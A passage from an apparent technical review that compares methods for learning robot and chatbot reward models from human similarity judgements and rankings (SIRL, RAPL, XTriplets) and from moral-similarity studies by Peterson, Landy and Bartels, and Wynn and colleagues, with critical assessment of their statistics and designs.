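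In the grid, SIRL predicted the true features better than all the alternatives and led to better reward models, even with only 100 similarity answers. With the arm, reward models built on the SIRL encoder did no better than chance at 100 answers. Starting from the variational autoencoder helped, but only to the level of the autoencoder alone. With more answers, SIRL began to beat the alternatives, and with 1,000 it beat all of them.

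The size of the encoder may explain part of the difference. The layer sizes given in *SIRL* imply about 20,000 adjustable weights for the grid encoder and about 3.1 million for the arm encoder. In comparison, 100 odd-one-out answers carry at most 158 bits of information. Four features mattered in both environments, so a developer can't work out how many answers to collect from the number of features alone.

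Random encoders often did better than encoders trained on preferences, which surprised the researchers. In the preference test, the random encoder could still change during reward training, which amounts to learning the reward from scratch. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the early preferences taught the encoder patterns that happened to fit the training rewards, and that these patterns then made new rewards harder to learn. Dividing the answers among more people didn't reliably help. At N = 100, each of the 50 simulated people contributed only two answers.

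This is good evidence that preferences don't always train the better encoder. But the simulation favours SIRL, because the program judged similarity by exactly the four features that decided the rewards, and it never made a mistake. The simulation therefore shows what similarity answers can do if people notice everything they value and nothing else. Giving each method the same number of answers also favours SIRL somewhat, since an odd-one-out answer can carry more information than a pairwise preference and would require a person to watch three movements instead of two.

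### Ten people and a robot arm

Bobu and colleagues then recruited ten people aged 20 to 28 from their campus, most with a technical background. The researchers reused the simulated arm but removed the simulated person from the scene, which left two features: height above the table and distance from the laptop. Participants could replay the movements, see their paths and rotate the view.

Each participant first answered 100 odd-one-out questions. The researchers then gave each participant a scenario, such as a kitchen where smoke means the robot should stay high above the table, and asked 100 pairwise preference questions about it. They used all 1,000 odd-one-out answers to train one shared encoder. For each participant, they trained a reward model on 70 of the preferences and tested it on the other 30, repeating this with 50 different splits.

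The shared encoder predicted the two features about twice as well as a random encoder (p < .0001). Its advantage in predicting preferences was smaller (p = .025), and well below its advantage in the simulations. Based on the test statistics, the choice of encoder explained about 25% of the variation in accuracy with real preferences, compared with 47% when a program supplied the preferences, so noise in people's preference answers probably accounts for some of the drop.

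The researchers also trained ten more encoders, each without one participant's similarity answers, and tested each encoder on that participant's preferences. The result was almost the same as with the shared encoder (p = .043). A thousand answers from ten people is 100 each, but if the encoder works for newcomers, a company could collect those answers once and use them for any number of customers.

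The evidence for sharing is still thin. The researchers ran three significance tests on preference accuracy. A standard correction for three tests would require a p-value below .017, and neither .025 nor .043 is that low. All ten participants had also heard the same explanation of the same two features, which gave them an unusually good reason to agree on what makes movements similar.

The study with people compared SIRL only with a random encoder, which didn't use the 1,000 similarity answers. In effect, it compared 100 similarity answers plus 70 preferences per participant with 70 preferences alone. A comparison with 170 preferences each would have been more useful to a developer serving only these ten people, since participants could have spent the same effort on preference questions. The comparison with 70 preferences is fair for newcomers, who don't have to answer any similarity questions.

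### Are similarity answers independent of preference?

Bobu and colleagues call similarity questions "preference-agnostic", meaning that the answers should not depend on what a person wants the robot to do. If so, one encoder could serve people who want different things. They also report that some participants struggled to trade off the two features, and they concede that the questions may not be entirely neutral.

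Suppose movement A is low and far from the laptop, B is low and near it, and C is high and far from it. A matches B in height and C in distance. A person who thinks the laptop matters most will pick B as the odd one out, and a person who thinks height matters most will pick C. But someone who wants the robot to keep away from the laptop and someone who wants it close by, to leave the rest of the table free, can both pick B. The answers can therefore show which feature a person thinks is important without showing whether they prefer more or less of it.

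An encoder trained on such answers would weight each feature as the group did. As with the medical replies, the reward model can correct weights that are moderately wrong for a particular person, but it could not recover a feature that the person cares about and nearly everyone else ignored.

The study could not settle whether preferences affect the answers, because participants received their scenarios only after the similarity questions. That order made sense for training the encoder, since it kept the assigned preference out of the answers. To test for an effect, a researcher could tell half of the participants about the smoke beforehand and ask everyone about the same movements. If that half sorted by height more often than the others, it would suggest that preferences do affect the answers.

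A more basic problem is that participants didn't have to discover the features. The researchers say that they "almost 'engineered'" people's internal view of the task by explaining what might matter. The feature test then checked whether the encoder had recovered the two features participants had just been told about. So the improvement over a random encoder shows that novices can apply two named features consistently enough to train an encoder, but not that similarity questions reveal features nobody has named. Finding unnamed features would be the main reason to use these questions for chatbot replies, since a developer can't list in advance everything that makes one reply better than another.

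The encoder may also have mixed the two features together, since SIRL did slightly better on the six of ten scenarios that involved both height and the laptop. A mixed feature is useful to someone who wants the robot both high up and near the laptop, but less useful to someone who cares only about height. Six people are too few to be sure of this.

Participants said that they judged the same movements differently from different viewpoints, because the screen flattened a three-dimensional scene. In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* (2025), participants answered the same 25 preference questions about robot navigation in virtual reality and in two flat views. Researchers could use the same design to measure how the display affects answers to similarity questions. Bobu and colleagues also noticed that some questions took people longer than others, and suggested using response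 time to judge how far to trust an answer.

### What later work changed

*Aligning Robot and Human Representations* (2023), a survey of ways to learn features for robots, uses the SIRL results as a case study. It concludes that asking people about the features themselves usually produces a better-aligned encoder, if they give enough answers, but requires more effort from them. Later researchers have looked for ways to reduce that effort or ask more specific questions.

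*Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić, 2025) kept SIRL's symmetrised triplet loss but did not ask people about similarity. Its 25 participants chose videos, sounds and head movements that a small household robot would use to signal, for instance, that it was searching for something. An interface offered up to 100 options at a time, and participants tried out those that looked interesting. A program then built triplets from two options a participant had tried and one they had ignored, or the reverse. Trying an option took about 9 seconds on average, compared with 27 for picking a favourite from three.

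This avoids having to tell people what to care about, which Dennler and colleagues cite as an advantage over SIRL. But the answers are less neutral, because people mostly tried what appealed to them. Half of the training triplets treat two ignored options as alike, even though people can ignore a siren and a lullaby for different reasons.

The features still helped when 42 other people ranked signals. An encoder that combined this training with learning to reconstruct the signals predicted rankings best for videos and sounds. For head movements, it tied with a random encoder. Dennler and colleagues point out that gestures of fear and excitement have very similar joint positions but mean quite different things to people, so learning to reconstruct the positions makes an encoder represent these gestures as similar when it should separate them.

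*Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) addresses the trade-off problem by asking about one feature at a time. People see two situations and say in which one the robot better respects a given feature, such as its distance from the stove. They can also call the two equal, as they should when the stove is off and distance doesn't matter. This resembles an aspect-conditioned question, but it has only two items and asks which is better in the named respect. Pairwise preferences then determine how much each feature counts in the reward.

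In simulations, their method needed a tenth as many preference answers as methods that learned the features from several rewards at once. But it requires somebody to supply the list of features, which SIRL was meant to avoid. In a study with 12 people, participants taught the robot their own views of how context should matter. Those views differed, which is a reason to be cautious about sharing one encoder among many people.

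*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) reverses the two steps. People first state preferences, and the encoder learns from them to place preferred movements close together and away from the others. Similarity to the preferred group can then serve as the reward. People are never asked which movements are alike, and the embedding contains only what can be learned from their preferences.

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) separates features from reward, as SIRL does, but collects the features in plain language. If a user says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model can add distance from the laptop as a feature, broaden it to cover all electronics, and drop features that no longer matter. Demonstrations of the task then set each feature's weight. Broadening mattered in the tests. An older method that could only add features scored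 1.00 when a feature was missing but 0.59 when an existing feature was too narrow, on a scale from 0 (the worst possible behaviour) to 1 (the best).

No one has directly compared odd-one-out questions with this method or with those of Dennler and colleagues and Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, so it isn't clear which makes the best use of people's time. Language is the obvious choice when users can say what is wrong, but similarity questions might still find features that users can't put into words. The language method also makes an assumption much like SIRL's, that a correction reveals which features matter but not how much. That assumption is less plausible for a remark about spilling coffee on a laptop than for an odd-one-out answer, because the remark shows what the user wants and roughly how strongly.

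## Robot videos: ranking three by preference

In SIRL, people judged which robot movements were alike, and their answers might reflect what they noticed rather than what they wanted. In *What Matters to You?*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023) designed a method called RAPL (representation-aligned preference-based learning) that collects preferences from the start by having people rank three robot videos from best to worst. RAPL then treats each ranking as a judgment of which videos are alike.

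Their example is a robot that cleans a kitchen counter. Its owner might want it to stack plates by colour and stay well away from an expensive espresso machine. The robot sees only camera images, and an encoder trained on general images or videos won't necessarily pick out the features this owner cares about.

### From a ranking to a distance

Tian and colleagues use Sucholutsky and Griffiths's definition of alignment, which is based on anchored triplets. A robot's encoder matches a person's mental representation if both lead to the same answer for every triplet of videos. The researchers use a sample because nobody can inspect the person's representation and there are infinitely many triplets.

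That definition calls for similarity judgements, but RAPL collects rankings. Suppose someone ranks video A first, B second and C third, and judges them by a single reward r. The distance between two videos is then the difference between their rewards, and

$$r_A - r_B < r_A - r_C$$

because B has a higher reward than C. The best video is therefore always nearer to the second than to the third.

As in the middle-item test, the ranking only rules out B as the odd one out. If the rewards for A, B and C are 10, 9 and 2, the odd one out is C, but if they are 10, 3 and 2, it is A. Also asking for the odd one out would show whether A or C is further from B, and on a single scale the two answers together would order all three distances.

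RAPL uses only the comparison that starts from the best video. With d for the distance between two videos in the embedding, it uses the rule for anchored triplets to give the ranking a probability of

$$\sigma\big(d(A,C) - d(A,B)\big)$$

and adjusts the encoder to make the recorded rankings probable. On a single reward scale, the difference in brackets is simply $r_B - r_C$. The formula then becomes the Bradley-Terry rule for B against C, and the best video drops out. RAPL can learn something different from an ordinary pairwise preference only because its embedding has more than one dimension.

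RAPL therefore leaves some of the information in each ranking unused. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) cites a theoretical result by Zhu and colleagues that reward models learn more efficiently from whole rankings than from rankings split into separate pairs. RAPL keeps only one comparison from each ranking, which is even less information than the separate pairs provide, so any advantage it has must come from another part of the method.

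### Matching a video to a demonstration

Distances don't show which end of a scale is good, even when they come from preferences. RAPL learns this from demonstrations, which are videos of the task done the way the person likes. The robot's reward is higher the more closely its video matches one of them.

RAPL compares the two videos using optimal transport, because a frame-by-frame comparison would penalize a robot that did everything right but a little slowly. Imagine that each frame of the robot's video holds an equal pile of sand, and each frame of the demonstration has a hole that takes the same amount. Moving sand between two frames takes more effort the farther apart they are in the embedding. A program finds the way to fill all the holes with the least total effort, and the robot's reward is minus that total.

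Suppose each video has two frames, so each pile is half the sand. The robot's first frame is 0.1 from the demonstration's first frame and 0.9 from its second. The robot's second frame is 0.8 from the first and 0.3 from the second. Matching the frames in order costs half of 0.1 plus half of 0.3, or 0.20, while swapping them costs 0.85. The program chooses the cheaper plan and gives the robot −0.05 for its first frame and −0.15 for its second. In general, the reward for frame t is

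$$r(o_t) = -\sum_{t'} c\big(\phi(o_t), \phi(o^{+}_{t'})\big)\, \mu^{*}_{t,t'}$$

where $o_t$ is the robot's frame, $o^{+}_{t'}$ is a frame of the demonstration, c is the distance between their embeddings, and $\mu^{*}$ is the amount of sand moved between them. RAPL also uses the transport cost as the distance d when it trains the encoder, so training and reward rest on the same idea of closeness.

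Optimal transport ignores the order of frames, though. A video of a robot putting a cup in a drawer and one of it taking the cup out could contain the same frames in opposite order, and the transport cost between them would be zero. Luu, Ton and colleagues (2026) warn in *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies* that optimal transport often handles the order of steps in long tasks poorly. Their method gives credit for a step only if the robot has already covered the earlier ones. It also generates preference labels from demonstrations without asking anyone, so it misses any preference that the demonstrations don't reveal.

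### Tests with a simulated person

Tian and colleagues first tested RAPL in a simple two-dimensional simulation where a robot pushes objects to a goal. In the avoiding task, the robot and the object had to stay out of a forbidden zone. In the grouping task, the robot had to push two objects at once instead of one at a time. A program with a known reward formula, rather than a person, ranked 150 triplets of videos.

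RAPL started from an image encoder trained on ordinary photographs and used the rankings to fit a new last layer, which reduces each frame to 32 numbers. The researchers compared it with ordinary preference learning, which used the same 150 triplets to train a network that scores each image directly. They also compared it with a method that learned to recognise stages of the task from 500 demonstrations, then rewarded the robot for getting closer to the goal.

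Robots trained with RAPL's reward succeeded about 80% of the time at the avoiding task and 60% at the grouping task, roughly as often as robots trained on the true reward. The progress-based method gave high rewards to robots that headed for the goal through the forbidden zone. Ordinary preference learning did better than the progress-based method, and its rewards for example videos were close to RAPL's.

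The gap was much larger with a simulated robot arm. RAPL reached about 70% on the grouping task, again close to the result with the true reward, while no alternative got much above 10%. Five of the alternatives used the same optimal transport with other encoders, so optimal transport is not enough without a suitable encoder. In a harder version, the arm had to group rectangular blocks, leave cubes alone and ignore colour. RAPL succeeded about 65% of the time, while the alternatives stayed near 10%.

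The researchers also used rank correlation to measure how well each learned reward agreed with the true one over 100 videos, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning none. For the last row of the table, they trained the encoder on videos of one make of robot arm (Franka) and used it for another (Kuka).

| Task | RAPL | Ordinary preference learning | Best of four other encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
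| Grouping, Franka arm | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Grouping among distractors, Franka arm | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Grouping, Kuka arm | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.12 |

RAPL needed surprisingly few rankings. Its success rate at grouping fell from 70% with 150 rankings to 65% with 100, 58% with 50 and 45% with 25. Doubling the data for ordinary preference learning to 300 rankings helped it only slightly. Maps of which parts of the image influenced each network show that ordinary preference learning relied heavily on the robot's arm and the background, while RAPL relied on the objects and the goal, which may explain the difference.

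But the methods did not have quite the same data. RAPL had both the rankings and ten expert demonstrations to match, while ordinary preference learning had only the rankings, and the other encoders had demonstrations but no rankings. Rankings and demonstrations together clearly beat either alone in these tests, but it isn't clear how much of the gain came from turning rankings into distances. The researchers could have given ordinary preference learning the demonstrations too, for example by treating each one as preferred to the lower-ranked videos.

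### Twenty rankings from a real user

All of those rankings came from a formula. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024) extended the work to a real robot arm and rankings made by people. The arm had to pick up a cup by its handle, lift a bag of chips by its edges without crushing them, and take a fork by its handle and place it gently in a bowl. The researchers had trained the arm's controller on 100 demonstrations per task, which showed several ways of doing each task, so the arm often used a way the user disliked.

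The researchers trained RAPL's reward on 20 rankings per task from the user, then used it to generate 200 artificial rankings. They used these to adjust the controller directly, without further trial and error by the robot. Collecting 200 rankings by hand takes about a day per task, so collecting 20 should take roughly a tenth of that.

The user then graded the adjusted robot as good or bad in 15 arrangements of each task. The table gives the share graded good. The last column is for a controller adjusted on 100 rankings labelled entirely by hand.

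| Task | Before | Ordinary preference learning, 20 rankings | Ordinary preference learning, 60 rankings | RAPL, 20 rankings | 100 rankings by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Fork | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Chips | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Averaged over the tasks, RAPL scored 0.67, the same as 100 hand-labelled rankings. Ordinary preference learning scored 0.27 with 20 rankings, no better than the original controller, and 0.50 with 60. With only 45 trials per method, the lead over 20 rankings is about four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be luck. The lead over 60 rankings is less than two, so chance could account for it. (Both figures treat the trials as independent.)

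This is the strongest evidence for RAPL, because a person supplied the rankings and the robot handled real objects. But the preferences tested, such as not crushing the chips, are easy to see on video and probably uncontroversial. The fork task, where RAPL did worst, combined a preference about the grip with one about how the fork should land.

### Triplets across robot bodies

Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024) got a much worse result from a similar method, XTriplets, in *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*. They used the same toy world, where the task was to push three blocks into a zone. Their robots had four different bodies, a gripper and three sticks of different lengths. They trained each reward on videos of three bodies, including many failed attempts, and tested it on the fourth, the medium stick.

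The experiment compared XTriplets with two simpler uses of human feedback. A program simulated all the feedback. One alternative was ordinary preference learning on 5,000 pairs. The other sorted 600 videos into 18 groups by quality, then trained an encoder to line up the stages of videos within each group. XTriplets had far more data, with 4,000 training steps of 32 triplets each, though the program could draw the same videos repeatedly.

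Ordinary preference learning put 85% of pairs of new videos in the right order, compared with 71% for the sorted groups and 67% for XTriplets. Their rank correlations with the true reward were 0.80, 0.52 and 0.44, respectively. Robots trained with XTriplets' reward also performed poorly, while those trained with rewards from the two simpler methods pushed reasonably well.

On the short stick, whose videos were in the training data, XTriplets ordered only 55% of pairs correctly, hardly better than guessing, while ordinary preference learning got 84% right. The new body therefore doesn't explain XTriplets' poor results.

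Mattson and colleagues suspect that the mixed quality of the videos or their choice of distance measure is to blame. They used Euclidean distance instead of optimal transport. Their reward also measured how far a single frame was from an average picture of the goal, although the encoder had learned from comparisons of whole videos. In RAPL, the way the reward is computed better matches how the encoder was trained.

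A simpler problem may be the formula printed in the paper. For a ranking of A, B and C, it compares the distance from A to B with the distance from B to C, but the ranking doesn't determine which is shorter. With rewards of 10, 3 and 2, B is much closer to C, yet the formula would train the encoder to place B closer to A. The accompanying text describes A as the reference, as in RAPL, so this could be a misprint. If the code followed the printed formula, though, we could learn little about RAPL from the experiment.

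In another experiment, they scored videos by their closeness to something approved, training an encoder on pairwise preferences so that better videos would lie closer to a goal point. The result was almost identical to ordinary preference learning. They explain that if the goal point is fixed and the encoder can move everything else, the negative of the distance to that point is just a score that can't go above zero. A developer who did this with chatbot replies would have built an ordinary reward model.

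### One person's values

Rankings avoid the main danger of asking people which items are alike, which is that they may sort by layout. If someone ranked both lawful replies to the tenant above the harassing one, the encoder would learn to group the lawful replies together. But the analyst infers from the ranking that these replies are alike, without anyone having judged their likeness directly, so the encoder will also pick up the usual biases towards length and formatting.

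A drawback of RAPL is that its encoder learns only what affects one person's preferences on one task. In the test with rectangular blocks, colour was a distraction and a good encoder ignored it, but the owner who wants plates stacked by colour would need an encoder that captures it. Because RAPL changed only the last layer in the simulations, a developer could return to the original encoder and fit another layer, but each new user or task would need more rankings. SIRL's shared encoder was meant to avoid that extra work, but neither RAPL paper compares RAPL with SIRL. For a single user with a clear wish, 20 rankings take so little effort that sharing an encoder hardly matters.

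A system that serves many people could model their differences instead. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) describes VPL, a method that infers a hidden description of each user from that person's pairwise preferences. The reward then depends on both the situation and the description, so colour can still affect the reward for other users when one user is indifferent to it.

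Later work also raises the possibility that people don't need to align the encoder at all. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) started with only ten labelled pairs of clips. They used an existing video model to embed whole clips, then used optimal transport to match thousands of unlabelled clips to the labelled ones and copy the preferences across. A reward model trained on the result outperformed other methods given equally few labels. Untouched encoders failed in RAPL's tests, which seems to conflict with this result, but those encoders processed single images, and Luu and colleagues still trained a reward model on top of theirs. Their simulated labels also came from the benchmarks' own measures of success, whereas RAPL's tasks depended on how the owner wanted the job done.

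Training on triplets has some independent support. *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models* (2025) compared ways of training robot reward models that use both images and text, and found that rewards learned with a triplet loss agreed best with the true reward on tasks kept out of training. This makes it less likely that XTriplets failed because it used triplets. Running RAPL and XTriplets on the same videos, changing only the distance, would test the explanation that Mattson and colleagues favour.

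## Ethics cases and everyday acts: asking for moral similarity

RAPL infers which videos people find similar from their preferences. Researchers in ethics and psychology have asked about similarity directly, for example whether internet censorship in China is morally similar to a dispute over fracking in a Texas town. If answers about similarity can carry normative judgements, these studies should show it. A search found no odd-one-out studies with moral items, although one could easily exist under another name, such as the "triad test" used by anthropologists. The studies below used pair ratings or likelihood judgements instead.

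### Finding the nearest paradigm case

Aristotle wrote that we should treat like cases alike. The philosopher Peterson (2017) proposes a "geometric method" for applied ethics, inspired by Peter Gärdenfors's theory that concepts are regions in a space of similarities. Each point in Peterson's space is a case, a situation in which somebody has to choose, and the distance between two points represents how much the cases differ morally.

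Lokhorst (2018), in *Martin Peterson*, a review of the book in which Peterson developed the method, quotes its four steps. The user starts with paradigm cases, where there is little doubt about what to do and why, and finds the principle that best explains the verdict in each. The user then rates how similar all the cases are, including the doubtful ones, and assigns each doubtful case to the principle of its nearest paradigm. If $c_p$ is the paradigm case for principle p, a new case x falls under p when

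$$d(x, c_p) < d(x, c_q) \quad \text{for every other principle } q$$

Peterson defends five principles for the ethics of technology: cost-benefit, precaution, sustainability, autonomy and fairness. If a firm wants to sell a home battery that might catch fire, and people find this case more like the launch of the space shuttle Challenger than like any other paradigm case, the precautionary principle applies.

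Sharp borders between principles seem implausible, since many cases involve more than one. Verheyen and Peterson (2020), in *Can we Use Conceptual Spaces to Model Moral Principles?*, suggest giving each principle several paradigm cases and counting how often a new case falls under it. Suppose the paradigms for precaution lie at 0 and 2 on a line, and those for cost-benefit at 6 and 8. Pairing each precaution paradigm with each cost-benefit paradigm gives four pairs. A case at 3.5 is nearer to the precaution paradigm in three of them, so precaution applies to a degree of 75%.

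Peterson's map would not be enough for a reward model, because it places situations, whereas a reward model scores the options within a situation. Launching the shuttle and delaying the launch belong to the same case, so they would share one point. For a chatbot, the map would place prompts rather than replies. The developer could use the nearest paradigm to find which principle to consult, but someone would still have to work out which reply that principle favours.

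### Similar in what respect?

Another philosopher, Shrader-Frechette, makes the main objection in *The Ethics of Technology*, a 2017 review that shares its title with Peterson's book. She argues that it is incoherent to ask how morally similar two cases are without naming a respect in which to compare them, such as fairness or catastrophic consequences. Each person will probably choose a different one, so averaging their answers would combine measures of different things, like averaging people's heights with their weights.

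Three invented cases illustrate the problem. In the first, a chemical plant might explode, but only its owners live nearby. In the second, a similar plant is next to a poor neighbourhood that gets nothing from it. In the third, a bus company drops its only route through that neighbourhood. Someone thinking about catastrophe will pick the bus route as the odd one out, and someone thinking about fairness will pick the first plant. If people split evenly, the pooled answers put the second plant halfway between the other two cases, a view that neither group holds.

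Peterson had anticipated this. He doubted that people can compare cases accurately on dimensions someone else has fixed in advance, and he left it to the researcher to interpret the dimensions once the map exists. Shrader-Frechette replies that if people can't compare cases on a named dimension, we have no reason to trust their comparisons on an unnamed one. In the experiments on generated images, people managed to compare pictures by a named aspect. This suggests that Peterson was too pessimistic, at least about lighting and pose, though fairness may be harder to compare.

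Lokhorst raises the same objection and lists more than a hundred virtues, from acceptance to zeal, that might serve as the respect in which cases are compared. He also asks why there are five principles, and why these five. Paradigm cases for four or six principles would divide the space just as neatly, so the geometry can't justify the choice of these five.

Shrader-Frechette also criticises the descriptions of the cases, which were 100 to 200 words long. Peterson's climate case covered only sustainability, and most respondents chose the sustainability principle for it. She suggests that more of them might have chosen fairness if the description had mentioned that poor countries caused the least warming and will suffer the most from it. If she is right, the answers partly depend on which facts the researcher chose to include.

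Peterson answered both reviewers in 2018, but only on conceptual points. The 2020 study with Verheyen was meant to supply the missing data.

### Ten cases in 45 pairs

Verheyen and Peterson collected completed surveys from 475 students in a compulsory engineering-ethics course at Texas A&M University. They kept the answers of 392, after removing students who failed an attention check, didn't understand the instructions or admitted making too little effort. The students read ten cases, two for each of the five principles. The two for precaution were the Challenger disaster and the question of whether the solvent trichloroethylene causes cancer. The researchers avoided pairing cases that were superficially similar.

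Each student rated all 45 pairs on a seven-point scale in answer to "How similar are the following cases from a moral point of view?" Students were told to ignore accidental factual, physical or historical similarities. They also chose which of the five principles, if any, should decide each case. One group did this before rating similarity and the other afterwards.

The researchers averaged the ratings and applied multidimensional scaling, which places items as points so that the distances between them match the ratings as closely as possible. In three dimensions, the two cases for each principle lay close together. In two dimensions, the autonomy and fairness cases overlapped, and Verheyen and Peterson concede that someone could take this as a reason to prefer four principles. The maps looked much the same whichever task came first, so seeing the list of principles in the survey didn't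 produce the pattern. But students in an engineering-ethics course may have come across such principles in class.

A three-dimensional map of ten cases has 30 coordinates to match 45 average ratings, so even random ratings will fit fairly well. The researchers therefore compared the map's mismatch with the ratings, called stress, with the stress for random data. Stress was 0.088 in both groups, just under the cut-off of 0.092, while random ratings averaged 0.140. The maps did better in a second test. When the researchers shuffled the real ratings among the pairs, the fit was almost never as good (p < .001).

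Students disagreed a great deal. The average correlation between two students' ratings was 0.29 in one group and 0.23 in the other, so one student's ratings accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in another's. This disagreement can't come from some students using higher numbers than others, because that doesn't affect a correlation. Part of it may come from carelessness, but nobody rated the same pair twice, so each student's consistency is unknown. The principle the researchers intended was the most popular choice for every case, but only 9% of students chose it for all ten.

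Yet the reliability of the averaged ratings was 0.99. Both figures can be true, because averaging removes individual differences. If two people's ratings correlate at r, the reliability of the average of k people's ratings is

$$\frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

With r at 0.29 and 173 students, the reliability is 0.99. Verheyen and Peterson present this as evidence against Shrader-Frechette, but it doesn't refute her view. If half of all students judged by fairness and half by catastrophe, every large sample would contain about the same mixture and produce about the same average, even though that average described no individual student.

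A further analysis, which bears more directly on her objection, gives each student a weight on each dimension of the shared map, stretching or shrinking the map to fit that student's ratings. A student who ignored a dimension would get a weight near zero on it, but the lowest weight for any student was 0.76. So the students seem to have used the same dimensions to different degrees, like the people in the medical example who weighted correctness and style differently, rather than splitting into camps that each used a single dimension. Students who assigned more cases to unintended principles also fitted the map less well, with correlations between 0.26 and 0.35, which suggests that some of the disagreement was about ethics and not just noise.

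The map's structure comes mainly from each case lying near the other case for the same principle. When the researchers kept only one case per principle, most of the 32 possible sets of five fitted no better than shuffled ratings. The students could tell which cases belonged together, but their ratings give little evidence about whether, say, precaution is closer to sustainability than to fairness. Because the researchers had chosen the pairs to exemplify five principles, the five clusters do not show that likeness questions uncover principles nobody had in mind. The robot arm study had the same limitation, since its participants had heard which two features mattered.

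Stable maps required more students than reliable ratings did. With random samples of 20 students, average reliability was close to 0.9, but 50% of the three-dimensional maps in one group and 37% in the other failed at least one of the two tests of fit. With 80 students, the failure rates fell to 14% and 1%. A developer should therefore check the embedding itself rather than rely on the reliability of the ratings.

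Moral cases also take longer to judge than photographs. The median student spent 26 minutes on 45 comparisons and ten choices of principle, or about 28 seconds per answer, including reading time. Workers who compared objects took under three seconds per answer. Ten cases would give 120 possible odd-one-out questions, and people could reuse what they had already read. If each question used new chatbot replies, they would have to read three new texts every time.

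### Asking what someone would do next

If "how similar?" is too vague, researchers can ask a more definite question. In *An Empirically-Derived Taxonomy of Moral Concepts*, Landy and Bartels (2017) told people about one thing a person had done and asked how likely that person was to do another. For example, if someone pushes ahead of another person in a long line, how likely are they to drive past an injured man on an empty road? If people see two wrongs as the same kind of thing, learning that someone did one should make the other seem more likely. Landy and Bartels preferred this to a similarity question because people want to understand others' morals largely to predict what they will do.

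The researchers took their categories from Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, with liberty as a later addition. The theory groups care, fairness and liberty as concerns that protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and purity as concerns that hold communities together. The researchers wrote seven violations of each concern and matched the six sets on how wrong people judged them to be. They added seven breaches of etiquette and seven innocent acts such as parasailing. In the first study, 372 people each made 64 judgements.

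People agreed enough to justify a common map, but the map didn't follow the theory's two groups. Violations of care, fairness, loyalty and authority clustered together with bad manners. Landy and Bartels call this cluster "propriety" and treat purity and liberty as separate categories. The purity category looks weak, though, because the average likelihood linking two purity violations was 36%, about the same as that linking purity with care (37%) or authority (38%).

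Two follow-up studies came close to using anchored triplets. In one, people read about a single act and chose which of two others the same person was more likely to commit. Where the two groupings made different predictions, people's choices matched the new grouping 74% of the time. In the other, people read about two offenders and chose which was more likely to commit a third act, and their choices matched the new grouping 61% of the time. Some of this agreement reflects how common the acts are, since purity violations are rare whoever commits them. When the researchers subtracted each act's baseline likelihood in a later study, the new grouping still did better, but by a smaller margin.

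The question about likelihood mostly avoids the objection to Peterson's method, because it tells people what to judge, but it is further from measuring what they value. People linked care violations as strongly with bad manners (53%) as with unfairness (52%). That makes sense as a prediction, because a person who breaks one social rule may well break others. It would be dangerous as a guide to reward, because it treats failing to say "excuse me" as similar to leaving an injured man in the road. Landy and Bartels distinguish between what we value in others' behaviour and what we expect of them. They also matched the violations for wrongness, which removed most of the differences in severity that a reward model would have to learn.

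### Fifty acts and a neutral question

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2023, later revised), Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths connected similarity judgements with rewards. They adapted 50 short descriptions of acts from a dataset of ethical judgements. Some acts are plainly wrong ("Steal a quarter from the store keeper"), some are harmless ("Wear a scary costume to the costume party"), and many are merely unreasonable, such as demanding an A for handing in one paper.

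The similarity question asked people to rate "how similar the actions are" in a pair from 0 to 100, without mentioning morality. Two hundred people each rated 140 pairs, which gave more than 20 ratings for each of the 1,225 possible pairs. Another 200 people, 20 per scale, rated the acts on ten scales: morality, compassion, fairness, honesty, integrity, loyalty, enjoyability, difficulty, effect on popularity and effect on social status.

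The learning agent was a program that repeatedly chose one of ten acts on offer and received a reward close to the average human rating. It had 1,000 turns with half of the 50 acts, and then had to choose among the other half without further feedback. The researchers counted a choice as bad if people had rated the act below 50. The agent couldn't change its view of which acts were alike. It predicted the reward for an act x from the acts it had already tried:

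$$\hat{r}(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, k(x_i, x)$$

where k is the similarity of two acts and learning sets the weights α. If the agent loses points for stealing a quarter, it will expect to lose points for any act it regards as similar, so it need not try them all.

Wynn and colleagues also worked out which similarities matter most. Take two known acts, each 30 points below neutral, and a new act equally similar to both. In a simple version of their model, the prediction for the new act is

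$$\hat{r} = \frac{c_{\text{new}}\,(r_1 + r_2)}{1 + c_{\text{known}}}$$

where $c_{\text{new}}$ is the similarity of the new act to each known one and $c_{\text{known}}$ is the similarity of the known acts to each other. If these are 0.6 and 0.5, the prediction is −24. An agent that underestimates the first by 0.3 predicts −12, while one that overestimates the second by 0.3 predicts −20. A developer on a budget should therefore ask people to compare new replies with ones they have already judged, before asking for more comparisons among the judged ones.

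The human similarity ratings worked well for most values. The table compares an agent that used them with one that treated acts as similar if their descriptions were about equally long. It shows the number of bad choices in 1,000 turns.

| Value to learn | While learning: human similarities | While learning: length | New acts: human similarities | New acts: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 38 | 594 | 18 | 438 |
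| Fairness | 15 | 530 | 3 | 430 |
| Honesty | 35 | 633 | 75 | 547 |
| Compassion | 57 | 650 | 410 | 562 |
| Enjoyability | 60 | 680 | 398 | 578 |

So people's answers to a neutral question about similarity revealed a good deal about what they thought was right. This is the most encouraging of the similarity experiments described so far for a developer who wants to learn values. But on acts it hadn't tried, the agent did very well at morality and fairness and rather badly at compassion.

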